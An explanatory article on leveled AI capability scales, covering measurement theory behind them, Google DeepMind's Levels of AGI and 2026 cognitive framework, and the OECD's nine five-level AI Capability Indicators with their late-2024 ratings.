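# Leveled scales of AI capability: their basis in human abilities and their use in forecasting and governance

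## What a leveled scale is, and how human abilities are measured

A leveled capability scale is an ordered set of described grades that marks how far AI systems have progressed in a domain such as language, reasoning or handling objects. Many of these scales run from 1 to 5. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, has published nine such scales. Google DeepMind has published another, and researchers writing for the European Commission have proposed using ability levels under the EU's AI Act. All three groups draw on older work on measuring people.

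Leveled scales are meant to make AI progress easier to communicate. Researchers usually report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 87% means little to a minister who does not know how hard the questions are or how people would do on them. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, even AI researchers cannot easily tell how such results relate to work in real situations. Public debate tends to focus instead on whether a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. The answer is no both for a system that falls short of people in nine domains out of ten and for a successor that falls short in only one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue that without a clear measure,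 people both underestimate and overhype today's systems, and policymakers struggle to write sensible rules.

The designers of leveled scales give three purposes for them. The first is to provide a common language, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, offer DeepMind's levels as one for comparing models and assessing risks. The second is to track AI capability over time. The OECD expects a new benchmark to go out of date quickly, whereas human abilities hardly change, so a scale that refers to them should stay informative for longer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that levels also make it harder to change the criteria once a system has met them, but that DeepMind's scale has no fixed procedure for revising its levels. The third purpose is to trigger action. The OECD hopes its levels will help show where AI performance should raise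 ethical or safety concerns, for instance over autonomy in warfare or health care. Clear descriptions are enough for a common language, but tracking requires descriptions that stay the same for years, and a trigger requires a boundary sharp enough that two assessors would place the same system on the same side of it.

### What the numbers can bear

Because levels are numbered, people tend to do arithmetic with them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how much arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale shows only order. His example is mineral hardness, where a higher number means a harder mineral but doesn't show how much harder. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the same two temperatures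 in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so four hours is twice two hours in any unit of time.

Grades that consist of descriptions are ordinal unless someone does further work to space them. Level 4 is above level 2, but the descriptions don't establish that it is twice as high, or that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Comparisons of average levels can therefore depend on which numbers are used as labels. If system A reaches levels 2 and 4 in two domains and system B reaches level 3 in both, each averages 3. Relabeling the five grades 1, 2, 3, 7 and 12 keeps their order and so describes the same facts, but A now averages 4.5 and B still averages 3. With the labels 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, A averages 4 and B averages 5.

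Stevens did not want to outlaw such averages, which he thought often led to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians reject the typology itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use it to guide the design of statistical software ignore both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. This is a fair objection to treating scale types as a rulebook for statistics, but it does not support the claim that level 4 is twice level 2.

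### Compared with whom, or with what

Suppose a system correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about contracts. A norm-referenced score compares it with a group of people. If 60% of a sample of adults got fewer than 70 right, the system is at the 60th percentile, but the same 70 answers might put it at the 10th percentile among practising lawyers. A criterion-referenced score shows whether the system has achieved a described performance, such as finding two clauses that contradict each other, regardless of how many others can do it. Driving tests are scored this way, so a candidate can pass even if everybody else passes too.

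DeepMind's scale is norm-referenced at its upper levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes "Competent" as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" as the 90th, "Virtuoso" as the 99th, and "Superhuman" as outperforming everyone. The OECD's levels describe kinds of performance, so they are closer to criterion-referenced. A percentile means little without knowing who was in the sample, and a description of performance does not specify how often a system must succeed to count as able.

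### Ability as the difficulty passed half the time

The psychologist Thurstone (1937), in *Ability, motivation, and speed*, defined a person's ability as the degree of difficulty at which that person has an even chance of completing a task, given unlimited time. This definition, which test designers still use, puts ability and difficulty on the same scale.

Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind many modern tests, turns this idea into a curve. In its simplest form the probability of success is

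P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the ability of the person and b the difficulty of the item. When the two are equal, P is 50%. A person one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%. Analysts estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers, and richer versions add, for each item, a number for how sharply it separates stronger from weaker people.

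This makes scores from tests of unequal difficulty comparable. If system A gets 73% on items of difficulty 0 and system B gets 50% on items of difficulty 2, their abilities are 1 and 2, so B is more capable despite its lower percentage. Burnell and colleagues suggest this kind of model as a more robust alternative to adding up task scores. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much of each ability a task demands, then apply Thurstone's 50% rule to AI models. But under this rule, a system whose ability is exactly 4 fails half the tasks of difficulty 4, which few employers would accept. On the simple curve, its success rate reaches 88% only when tasks are two units easier.

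### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

All of this requires a list of abilities to measure. The list that psychologists recognise most widely comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory starts from Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Spearman pioneered factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that would account for such correlations. Suppose that scores on vocabulary and general knowledge tests correlate at 0.6, scores on number series and shape puzzles also correlate at 0.6, and every other pair correlates at 0.3. Two factors fit this pattern, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning with new material. The correlations between the two groups of tests are weaker but not zero, so the factors must themselves correlate (at 0.3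 divided by 0.6, or 0.5, if all four tests reflect their factors equally well). A higher-level factor can account for this correlation.

Carroll did this with more than 460 data sets, which he reanalysed for a 1993 book. He sorted abilities into three strata. The top stratum is a general factor, *g*. The middle stratum contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom stratum contains dozens of narrow abilities. Researchers have never settled on the number of broad abilities. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, lists eight for Carroll's original model and 16 for an updated CHC, while Burden and colleagues use a version with ten. An AI scale based on the CHC list therefore depends on which version it uses.

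Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*, despite the joint name for their theories. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test author Richard Woodcock got both men to agree to an umbrella term in 1999, largely for convenience while two test batteries were in preparation. Horn held that *g* was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew, who worked with both men, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

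The correlations alone cannot settle that dispute, because other mechanisms can produce them too. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes two. Any two tests may draw on some of the same basic processes, or abilities may help each other grow, as language and thinking do. In its simplest form, the second model implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor. So *g* could be a common cause of test scores, as temperature is of the readings on several thermometers, or only a summary of them, as an economic index is of its parts.

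Other critics question the data behind the analysis. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized “g”*, argues that researchers favoured tests of higher mental processes and left out the senses. The average correlation of 0.29 that Carroll reported corresponds to a general factor that accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores, compared with 23.8% in five studies that included sensory tasks. The samples were also selective. South Africa is the only African country among those that *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists as sources of Carroll's data. Critics also say the evidence is circular, because test authors used the theory to design the Woodcock-Johnson batteries and then used data from those batteries to confirm the theory. McGrew, who helped develop the batteries, accepts that this was a problem in the early years but considers it moot now. He cites an analysis of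 subtests from six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. That is good evidence that the groupings hold beyond one publisher's tests, but it doesn't settle the status of *g*.

Factor analysis limits what the CHC list can cover, because it works on differences between people. An ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, such as recognising a cup on a table, produces hardly any correlations, so the analysis barely detects it. CHC therefore describes how people differ and is not a full inventory of what minds do. Whether such a description suits machines is a separate dispute.

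### Frameworks that already have levels

CHC lists abilities but does not divide them into levels. The US occupational database O*NET lists 52 abilities, including physical ones such as stamina and arm-hand steadiness, and gives each a level scale that goes up to 7. Everyday examples, called anchors, mark points on each scale. For oral comprehension, level 2 is "Understand a television commercial", level 4 is "Understand a coach's oral instructions for a sport" and level 6 is "Understand a lecture on advanced physics".

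O*NET rates an occupation by averaging eight analysts' ratings. The mean rating for financial managers on oral comprehension was 4.50, with a standard deviation of 0.53, which is what four ratings of 4 and four of 5 would give. Averaging treats the scale's anchors as evenly spaced, but nobody has shown that the coach anchor is midway between the commercial and the physics lecture.

Anchors also become dated, and O*NET has replaced some of them. In an older file, the anchor for level 6 of written comprehension was understanding an instruction book on repairing missile guidance systems. In a later file, the book is about repairing artificial intelligence systems. The anchor for level 2 of oral expression changed from cancelling a newspaper by phone to ordering at a drive-thru. The revisers presumably meant to keep the difficulty constant, but the wording alone cannot guarantee it.

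The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC, ties its levels to tasks that large samples of adults have attempted. According to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, people and tasks share a 500-point scale in each of three domains (literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving). An adult who scores 300 in literacy has a 95% chance of succeeding at a task rated 250, 67% at one rated 300 and 28% at one rated 350. PIAAC therefore matches people to tasks at a 67% chance of success, whereas Thurstone used 50%. By interpolation, the same adult would have a 50% chance at a difficulty of roughly 320, so the choice of success rate alone shifts the matched difficulty by about 20 points.

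Levels are bands on this scale. In the middle of the literacy range, each band is 50 points wide, with Level 2 starting at 226, Level 3 at 276 and Level 4 at 326. The task of finding how long a code in a bank's short text message is valid has a difficulty of 161, which is below Level 1. The task of using a blog and an article to work out which statement both the blogger and a study's director would accept has a difficulty of 362, which is in Level 4. A person at the bottom of a band can expect to get about half of that band's tasks right, and a person near the middle about two thirds.

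Dividing a scale into bands can exaggerate small differences in difficulty and hide larger ones. A question about a bicycle-rental brochure (215) is Level 1 and one about reviews of photo apps (230) is Level 2, although only 15 points separate them. A search through a recycling website (270) is also Level 2, although it is 40 points harder than the app-review question. The bands are less informative at the ends of the scale. Grotlüschen, Nienkemper and Duncker-Euringer (2020) object that "below Level 1" lumps all the lowest proficiencies together. At the top, the literacy test contained no Level 5 tasks, mostly for lack of testing time, so the official description of Level 5 is partly conjecture based on the hardest Level 4 tasks.

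### Two ways of borrowing

Designers of AI scales take two things from this work, either of which can be used without the other. One is the list of abilities. Earlier researchers expanded CHC for AI into a list of 14 abilities, including planning and modelling other minds. Burden and colleagues start from this list and select four domains for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. A proposed AGI score follows CHC even more closely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes that proposal's definition of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency.

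AI scales also borrow the practice of defining levels by what people can do. DeepMind does this explicitly with percentiles, as do Burden and colleagues, who suggest a calibration in which about one person in 1,000 can solve a level 3 task. The OECD compares AI with people mainly at the top of its scales, where level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability.

Burnell and colleagues take ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They propose to score a system on each faculty by the share of a human sample that it outperforms, using adults with at least an upper secondary education. The list of faculties and the choice of sample can each be flawed independently. If the list omits an important ability, collecting more human data will not reveal the omission. A different sample would change the scores even if the list stayed the same. For example, if participants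 needed a university degree, a system could drop below the median without having changed. The OECD's argument that human abilities stay fixed over time supports comparing AI with people, but it gives no reason to choose one list over another, whether it has ten faculties, 14 abilities or the OECD's own nine.

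## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its cognitive framework

DeepMind's levels predate the OECD's scales and the European proposal. They were first circulated in November 2023, when some researchers thought chatbots were already AGI and others expected machines to broadly outperform people within about a decade. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them.

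Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should be based on capabilities rather than processes, so a system need not think as people do or be conscious to qualify. The definition should also require both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were AGI because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a system that can write code but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count.

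"Levels of AGI" counts physical skill as adding to generality but does not require it. The paper does require metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, for example by knowing when to ask for help. Demonstrating an ability is enough, so an AI that could do an accountant's job would qualify as having that ability even if the law forbade firms to use it. The test tasks should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble things people value outside the laboratory, even if such tasks are harder to score than a quiz.

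The sixth principle is to describe a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, which is why the framework has levels. This also places rival definitions of AGI on one scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to level 1. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits level 4. Many of the others best match level 2, including one that Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, helped to popularise: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what the system can do and disagree only about which level should be called AGI.

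### The grid of performance and generality

Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. The grid has only two columns for generality, or breadth. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Anchor | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
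|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
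| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

The comparison group depends on the level: an unskilled human for level 1, adults who have the relevant skill for levels 2 to 4, and all humans for level 5. For English writing, the skilled group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 0 means no AI, so an AI system that does worse than an unskilled human has no level.

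To receive a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depended on factual accuracy. Their overall rating was therefore level 1, "Emerging AGI". These ratings are now dated, and they rested on the authors' judgement because there was no test to run.

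"Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. The rating shows how loose such judgements can be, since Expert requires at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and an illustrator might have rated it lower. The paper withheld Virtuoso because DALL-E 2 drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. It added that theSystem might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work.

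The paper also does not specify how many tasks count as "most". The authors expect the required share to be very high but short of 100%, and leave the figure to later research. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and a system is at the 90th percentile on 150 of them and below the median on the other 50. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 90%, the system is only Emerging, two levels lower. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the scale highly for building in generality from the start, but considers it only partly testable, because the scale sets requirements for future benchmarks without supplying a test that an assessor could run.

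### Why autonomy has its own scale

The paper grades autonomy separately, again from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks, such as summarising a set of documents. Level 3 is a collaboration between equals, and at level 4 the AI leads while a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. (Confusingly, the paper calls autonomy level 4 "AI as an Expert", although Expert is level 3 for performance.)

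Capability and autonomy have separate scales because a more capable system can be given more autonomy but does not have to be. Designers and users choose how much autonomy it gets, and their choice changes the risks. Morris and colleagues associate the consultant role with over-trust and targeted manipulation, and the agent role with misalignment (a system pursuing goals its users did not intend) and the concentration of power. Less autonomy can be the better choice even when more is available. For example, driving schools will still need cars that learners have to drive, even once cars can drive themselves everywhere.

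*Levels of AGI* connects its scales of capability and autonomy by estimating which capabilities "unlock" each role. An Emerging AGI is likely to be enough for a consultant, whereas a full agent is likely to need a Virtuoso AGI or better. People are already deploying agents without waiting for that level of capability. Kang and Aaron (2026), in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a talk about their work at Google's contest platform Kaggle, describe users who build agents and put them into real workflows without necessarily testing them. Such agents may not meet the paper's definition of level 5 autonomy, which assumes that the system acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. Their owners have still handed over control, and a scale that merged autonomy with capability would hide the mismatch between the control these agents have and what they can do.

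### The precedent of the driving levels

"Levels of AGI" takes as its precedent the levels of driving automation, which the engineering society SAE International defines in its standard J3016. The paper credits those levels with allowing clear discussion of policy and progress on autonomous vehicles. Like the AGI levels, they run from 0 to 5, but they grade who does the driving, not how well. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 it does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and a person must take over when it asks. At level 4 it is still limited to stated conditions, but nobody has to take over because it can bring the car to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions, so the car can go wherever a person could drive.

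A level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around one business park is not necessarily a better driver than a level 2 car on a mountain road. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and nobody measures it. The SAE standard states that a higher level does not imply a better system. In Stevens's terms, the driving levels are closer to labels than to an ordinal scale of quality. They correspond to the autonomy scale in the DeepMind paper, "Levels of AGI". On its separate performance scale, "Levels of AGI" tentatively places a level 5 car at level 4 or 5 for narrow AI.

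Legal responsibility depends on who is driving. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles have applied to levels 3 to 5, and in 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving systems at level 2 and above. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which does not use numbered levels, the test is whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally while no person is controlling it or monitoring it in order to step in. Unlike J3016, this test includes a standard of performance.

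Critics worry most about level 3, where a driver who has stopped paying attention may have to take over at short notice. They also object that the numbering leads buyers to assume a higher level is safer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, stresses that a vehicle can conform to J3016 without being safe. DeepMind's performance levels avoid this confusion because they do rank quality, but using them requires measuring that quality.

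### What it would take to show that a system is Expert

The paper's rule that the comparison adults must possess the relevant skill sets no minimum level of skill, so a system's rating can depend on who counts as skilled. Suppose a system writes short English essays better than 90% of adults who are literate and fluent in English, the comparison group going by the paper's example, and the remaining 10% write for a living. The system is then at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and rates Expert. But if "skilled" means people who write for a living, the same system is worse than all of them and rates Emerging at best.

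The tasks need to be chosen as carefully as the people. They should be things that adults have reason to write, such as a letter of complaint or an explanation of a new rule to a colleague, and graders should not know which texts came from a machine. Morris and colleagues suggest that whether the people should have tools may depend on the task. In their example, the useful comparison for judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough is a person driving a car with modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. For essays, the realistic alternative is now often a person with a chatbot, so a human baseline collected that way would partly measure AI.

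Sampling error also makes a level hard to establish. If the system beats 90 of 100 randomly chosen writers, the 95% confidence interval for its true percentile runs from about 82 to 95, so the result does not show that it reaches the 90th percentile. To rule out a lower percentile with a 5% risk of error, the system would have to beat 96 of the 100, or about 916 of 1,000. Virtuoso requires a sample of at least 299 people even if the system beats them all, because a system exactly at the 99th percentile has a chance of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, of doing so. No sample can prove level 5, since someone outside it might do better.

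That evidence covers only one task. Rating a system as an Expert AGI would require similar evidence for most cognitive tasks, each with its own population of skilled adults. At 100 people per task, a benchmark of 200 tasks needs 20,000 test sittings, many of them by specialists whose time is expensive. The strongest objection to percentile anchors is that applying them might take years. The OECD also presents its indicators as a way to measure progress towards AGI and to check technology leaders' claims, but it relies on descriptions of performance instead of percentiles.

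### The 2026 framework

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, among them Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe from the earlier paper, proposed a way to do the measuring. They kept the comparison with people but replaced the open-ended set of "most cognitive tasks" with ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
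- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, because they require several basic faculties at once.

Each faculty divides into narrower abilities. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to carry out a plan, such as buying milk at the shop, and discarding outdated information. Some of these abilities are hard to apply to machines. People take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly as encoded fragments of words. The framework therefore lists text perception separately and suggests that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

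The protocol has three stages. First, assessors give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that their answers cannot be in the system's training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a sample of people, which should be large and demographically representative, does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, assessors find the system's percentile in that sample for each of the ten faculties, and these percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

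A system might score at the 97th percentile in reasoning, the 99th in memory and the 35th in social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would not let the two high scores make up for the low one. They regard a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness, likely to cause trouble in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every one. They also mention a stricter test, beating the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum score is hard to quantify.

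Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities do correlate, so the true share is larger, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, it would be only about one in 11 (assuming normally distributed scores). The framework therefore requires machines to have a balance of abilities that most people lack. This is reasonable for testing whether AI has the whole range of human abilities, but less so for testing whether it is as useful as a typical person.

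The framework also has to define "the system" being tested. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if the system can look up the answers, a memory test on historical events becomes a test of searching. Small differences in set-up can also affect results. Kang and Aaron recount that an AI company objected to its results on a Kaggle benchmark, reran the test with compaction switched on, and published much better ones. They say Kaggle had not enabled this feature, which condenses a long working history, for any model.

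### From skilled adults to a general sample

Changing the comparison group solves the recruitment problem, because one sample can take every test and nobody has to decide who counts as skilled. It also changes what a percentile means. If 5% of the general sample can write a computer program, a system that writes a crude but working one beats at least 95% of the sample, but it might rank last among programmers. For skills that nearly every adult has, such as following a conversation, the two groups are almost the same, so the percentiles are too. The percentiles differ most for specialised work, where the general sample is easier to beat.

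The 95th percentile in the 2026 framework is therefore not equivalent to "Expert" in the 2023 levels, and Burnell and colleagues do not convert their profiles into those levels. Comparing a system with a general sample of people works for faculties such as attention, which everyone uses, but it is a poor guide to whether the system could replace a tax lawyer. Burnell and colleagues call it critical to test a system on the actual work before deploying it, and say that researchers have yet to establish how the faculties relate to job performance.

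Even a general sample involves a choice about whom to leave out. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages and states of health would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which could make "human level" easier for AI to reach. DeepMind's requirement of an upper secondary education has the opposite effect. The 2026 paper proposes using human data only to set the units of a scale, much as an arbitrary choice once set the length of the metre, and then placing any group of people or any AI system on that scale.

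The choice may matter less among educated people. On *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests that includes social and situational awareness, the scores of the human groups spanned an average of 9.44 points, compared with 45.27 for the language models. High-school students did worst on the social and situational parts. Individuals usually differ more than groups do, so group differences are a poor guide to individual ones. But where individual scores are also close together, a gain of a few points can raise a system's percentile sharply by moving it past a large part of the sample.

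### The contest and what has followed

Several faculties had almost no good tests, so Burnell and colleagues launched the framework together with a Kaggle contest for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest ran from March 17 to April 16, 2026, and offered $200,000 in prizes: two of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

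One of the winners in executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. Its co-creator zxsimon explains in the blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that in some of the games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes midway. The winning strategy is straightforward, but models missed it. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and it kept building even after calling this a critical mistake.

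That looks like a failure of cognitive flexibility, which the game is designed to isolate. But Turn Bench's human baseline consists of five testers, all of whom found its battle games trivial, and a group of five can only give percentages in steps of 20. zxsimon also concedes that the games don't closely match real uses of AI or show that the results hold up under different prompts.

The grand prizes drew some criticism. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and users of the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was plainly AI-generated. The article is an opinion piece on a site that promotes software tools, and it offers no evidence beyond the complaint. A test written by AI could still be good if it isolates the faculty it is meant to measure. Kang and Aaron say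 that judging the novelty of entries still takes human experts, who often struggle to agree.

New tests supply only the first stage of the protocol. The framework paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and no ten-faculty profile of a real one appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest work follows other designs. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, text versions of 13 classic psychology experiments and compared the results with the original human data. One was the n-back task, in which a person watches a sequence and signals whenever an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Like people, the models responded more to lures, which are designed to be mistaken for matches, than to control items. But they also raised far more false alarms than people did at ordinary items.

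Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the cognitive ability each was supposed to involve, but these groups did not reliably predict the models' scores better than random groups of the same size. This is a bigger problem for a list of faculties than their first result, although their groups differed from DeepMind's ten and they used only 13 tasks. A percentile for "attention" is informative only if a model that does well on some attention tasks tends to do well on others, and researchers need to check this in machines separately from people.

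A profile could also miss reliability. Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative system can get very different results when it repeats the same task, and a percentile alone would not show this. In November 2026 Google released a 544-prompt reliability test, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presented along with another Kaggle contest.

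## The OECD's nine five-level scales

The OECD released its nine scales, called the AI Capability Indicators, in June 2025 as a trial (beta) version open to corrections. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems AI solved long ago, to level 5, which is full human equivalence. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system reaches a level only if it has most of the capability described at that level "consistently and reliably", so one excellent answer among several bad ones does not count.

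### How the OECD made the scales

The scales took five years to produce. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed them, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD asked some reviewers to judge whether the framework as a whole was comprehensive and others to assess a single scale in their own field. Each scale has its own credited authors, with one for manipulation and 14 for social interaction. A separate technical report contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

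The group chose to rate abilities rather than tasks. Economists who study automation usually divide an occupation into tasks and consider which ones a machine could do. The OECD regards this as a major advance in labour economics but a poor way to describe AI. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many for a minister to follow, and a single task usually requires several skills that AI may acquire at different speeds. Handling a customer's complaint, for example, takes language, a sense of how angry the customer is and knowledge of the refund rules. A short list of abilities is easier to follow, but ability ratings alone don't show whether a system can do a given task, because the system also has to combine the abilities. The OECD warns that capabilities from narrow applications may be hard to integrate into one general system.

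The OECD's argument that human abilities are a stable yardstick works for level 5, the only level that human ability defines on every scale. The lower levels mostly follow the order in which AI researchers have solved problems or expect to solve them, and some describe the technology of the time. On the language scale, level 3 includes improvement through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on selected examples), and level 4 includes major new versions without significant changes to the architecture. An ordinary adult can't meaningfully be placed at either level. A new way of building AI could make such descriptions obsolete even if human language did not change.

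### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD's "current" ratings describe the most advanced AI systems of November 2024, not those of late 2026. At that time, the leading large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots, included OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Domain | Rating | Leading systems in late 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
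| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Analysis of well-known systems on seven dimensions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planners and logic programs | Five to ten AI benchmarks for each level, and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Examples of systems; no comprehensive benchmark |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | LLMs | Three benchmarks whose questions the authors rated for difficulty |
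| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs | Analysis of how systems work inside |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | 120 applications and 32 component skills |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | 11 benchmark tasks, none covering levels 4 and 5 fully |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Literature review, workshops and interviews |

The OECD rates each domain by the best kind of AI in that domain, and no single system had all nine ratings. AlphaZero, the example for creativity, found surprising strategies in games such as chess but could not hold a conversation. The OECD puts the LLMs of 2024 at level 3 in language and in knowledge, but only at level 2 in creativity and roughly level 1 in problem solving. Anyone who reads the nine ratings as a description of a chatbot will therefore overrate it in at least two domains.

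Some ratings have much better support than others. The vision rating is based partly on a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The rating also uses estimates of the level of 32 component skills, drawn from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. In both the sample and the estimates, level 3 was the highest level with robust performance. The creativity rating is based only on examples.

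The metacognition scale differs from most of the others because its levels describe tasks rather than systems. Its ratings come from comparing LLMs' performance on benchmark questions with estimates of how much metacognition each question requires. One benchmark tests whether a model can tell which information it needs to answer a question, and another tests whether it can tell that a fact is unknowable. The OECD places GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" in the full scale but gives the domain a 2 in the overview.

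### Problem solving from level 1 to level 5

The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. They distinguish four sources of difficulty: the type of solution, the range of alternatives to consider, the expert knowledge involved, and the work of turning a situation into a well-defined problem. In the early decades of AI, the first two accounted for most of the difference between easy and hard problems. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the other two, so the scale largely measures how much of the problem a person has already defined for the system.

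At level 1, a system solves problems that someone has already written in precise terms. For example, it might be given a list of a hospital ward's nurses, a list of shifts and rules such as "nobody works two shifts in a row", and find a rota that obeys them all. The OECD's own examples include planning and scheduling, finding missing or inconsistent values in data, and diagnosing straightforward illnesses from structured test results.

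At level 2 the problem is still stated in the standard concepts of a field, but the system has to combine numbers with qualitative reasoning about space, time or change. It might work out that closing four beds would cause a queue in the emergency department, which would draw nurses away from the ward, and then work out when the rota would fail.

At level 3, the system defines the problem itself from a description in everyday language. The ward manager writes that Maria can't do nights this month and that Saturdays are always a mess, and the system translates this into constraints. The OECD compares level 3 problems to word problems in standardised tests for people. Level 3 also covers social and ethical problems that someone describes directly, such as working out what a person in a conversation intends.

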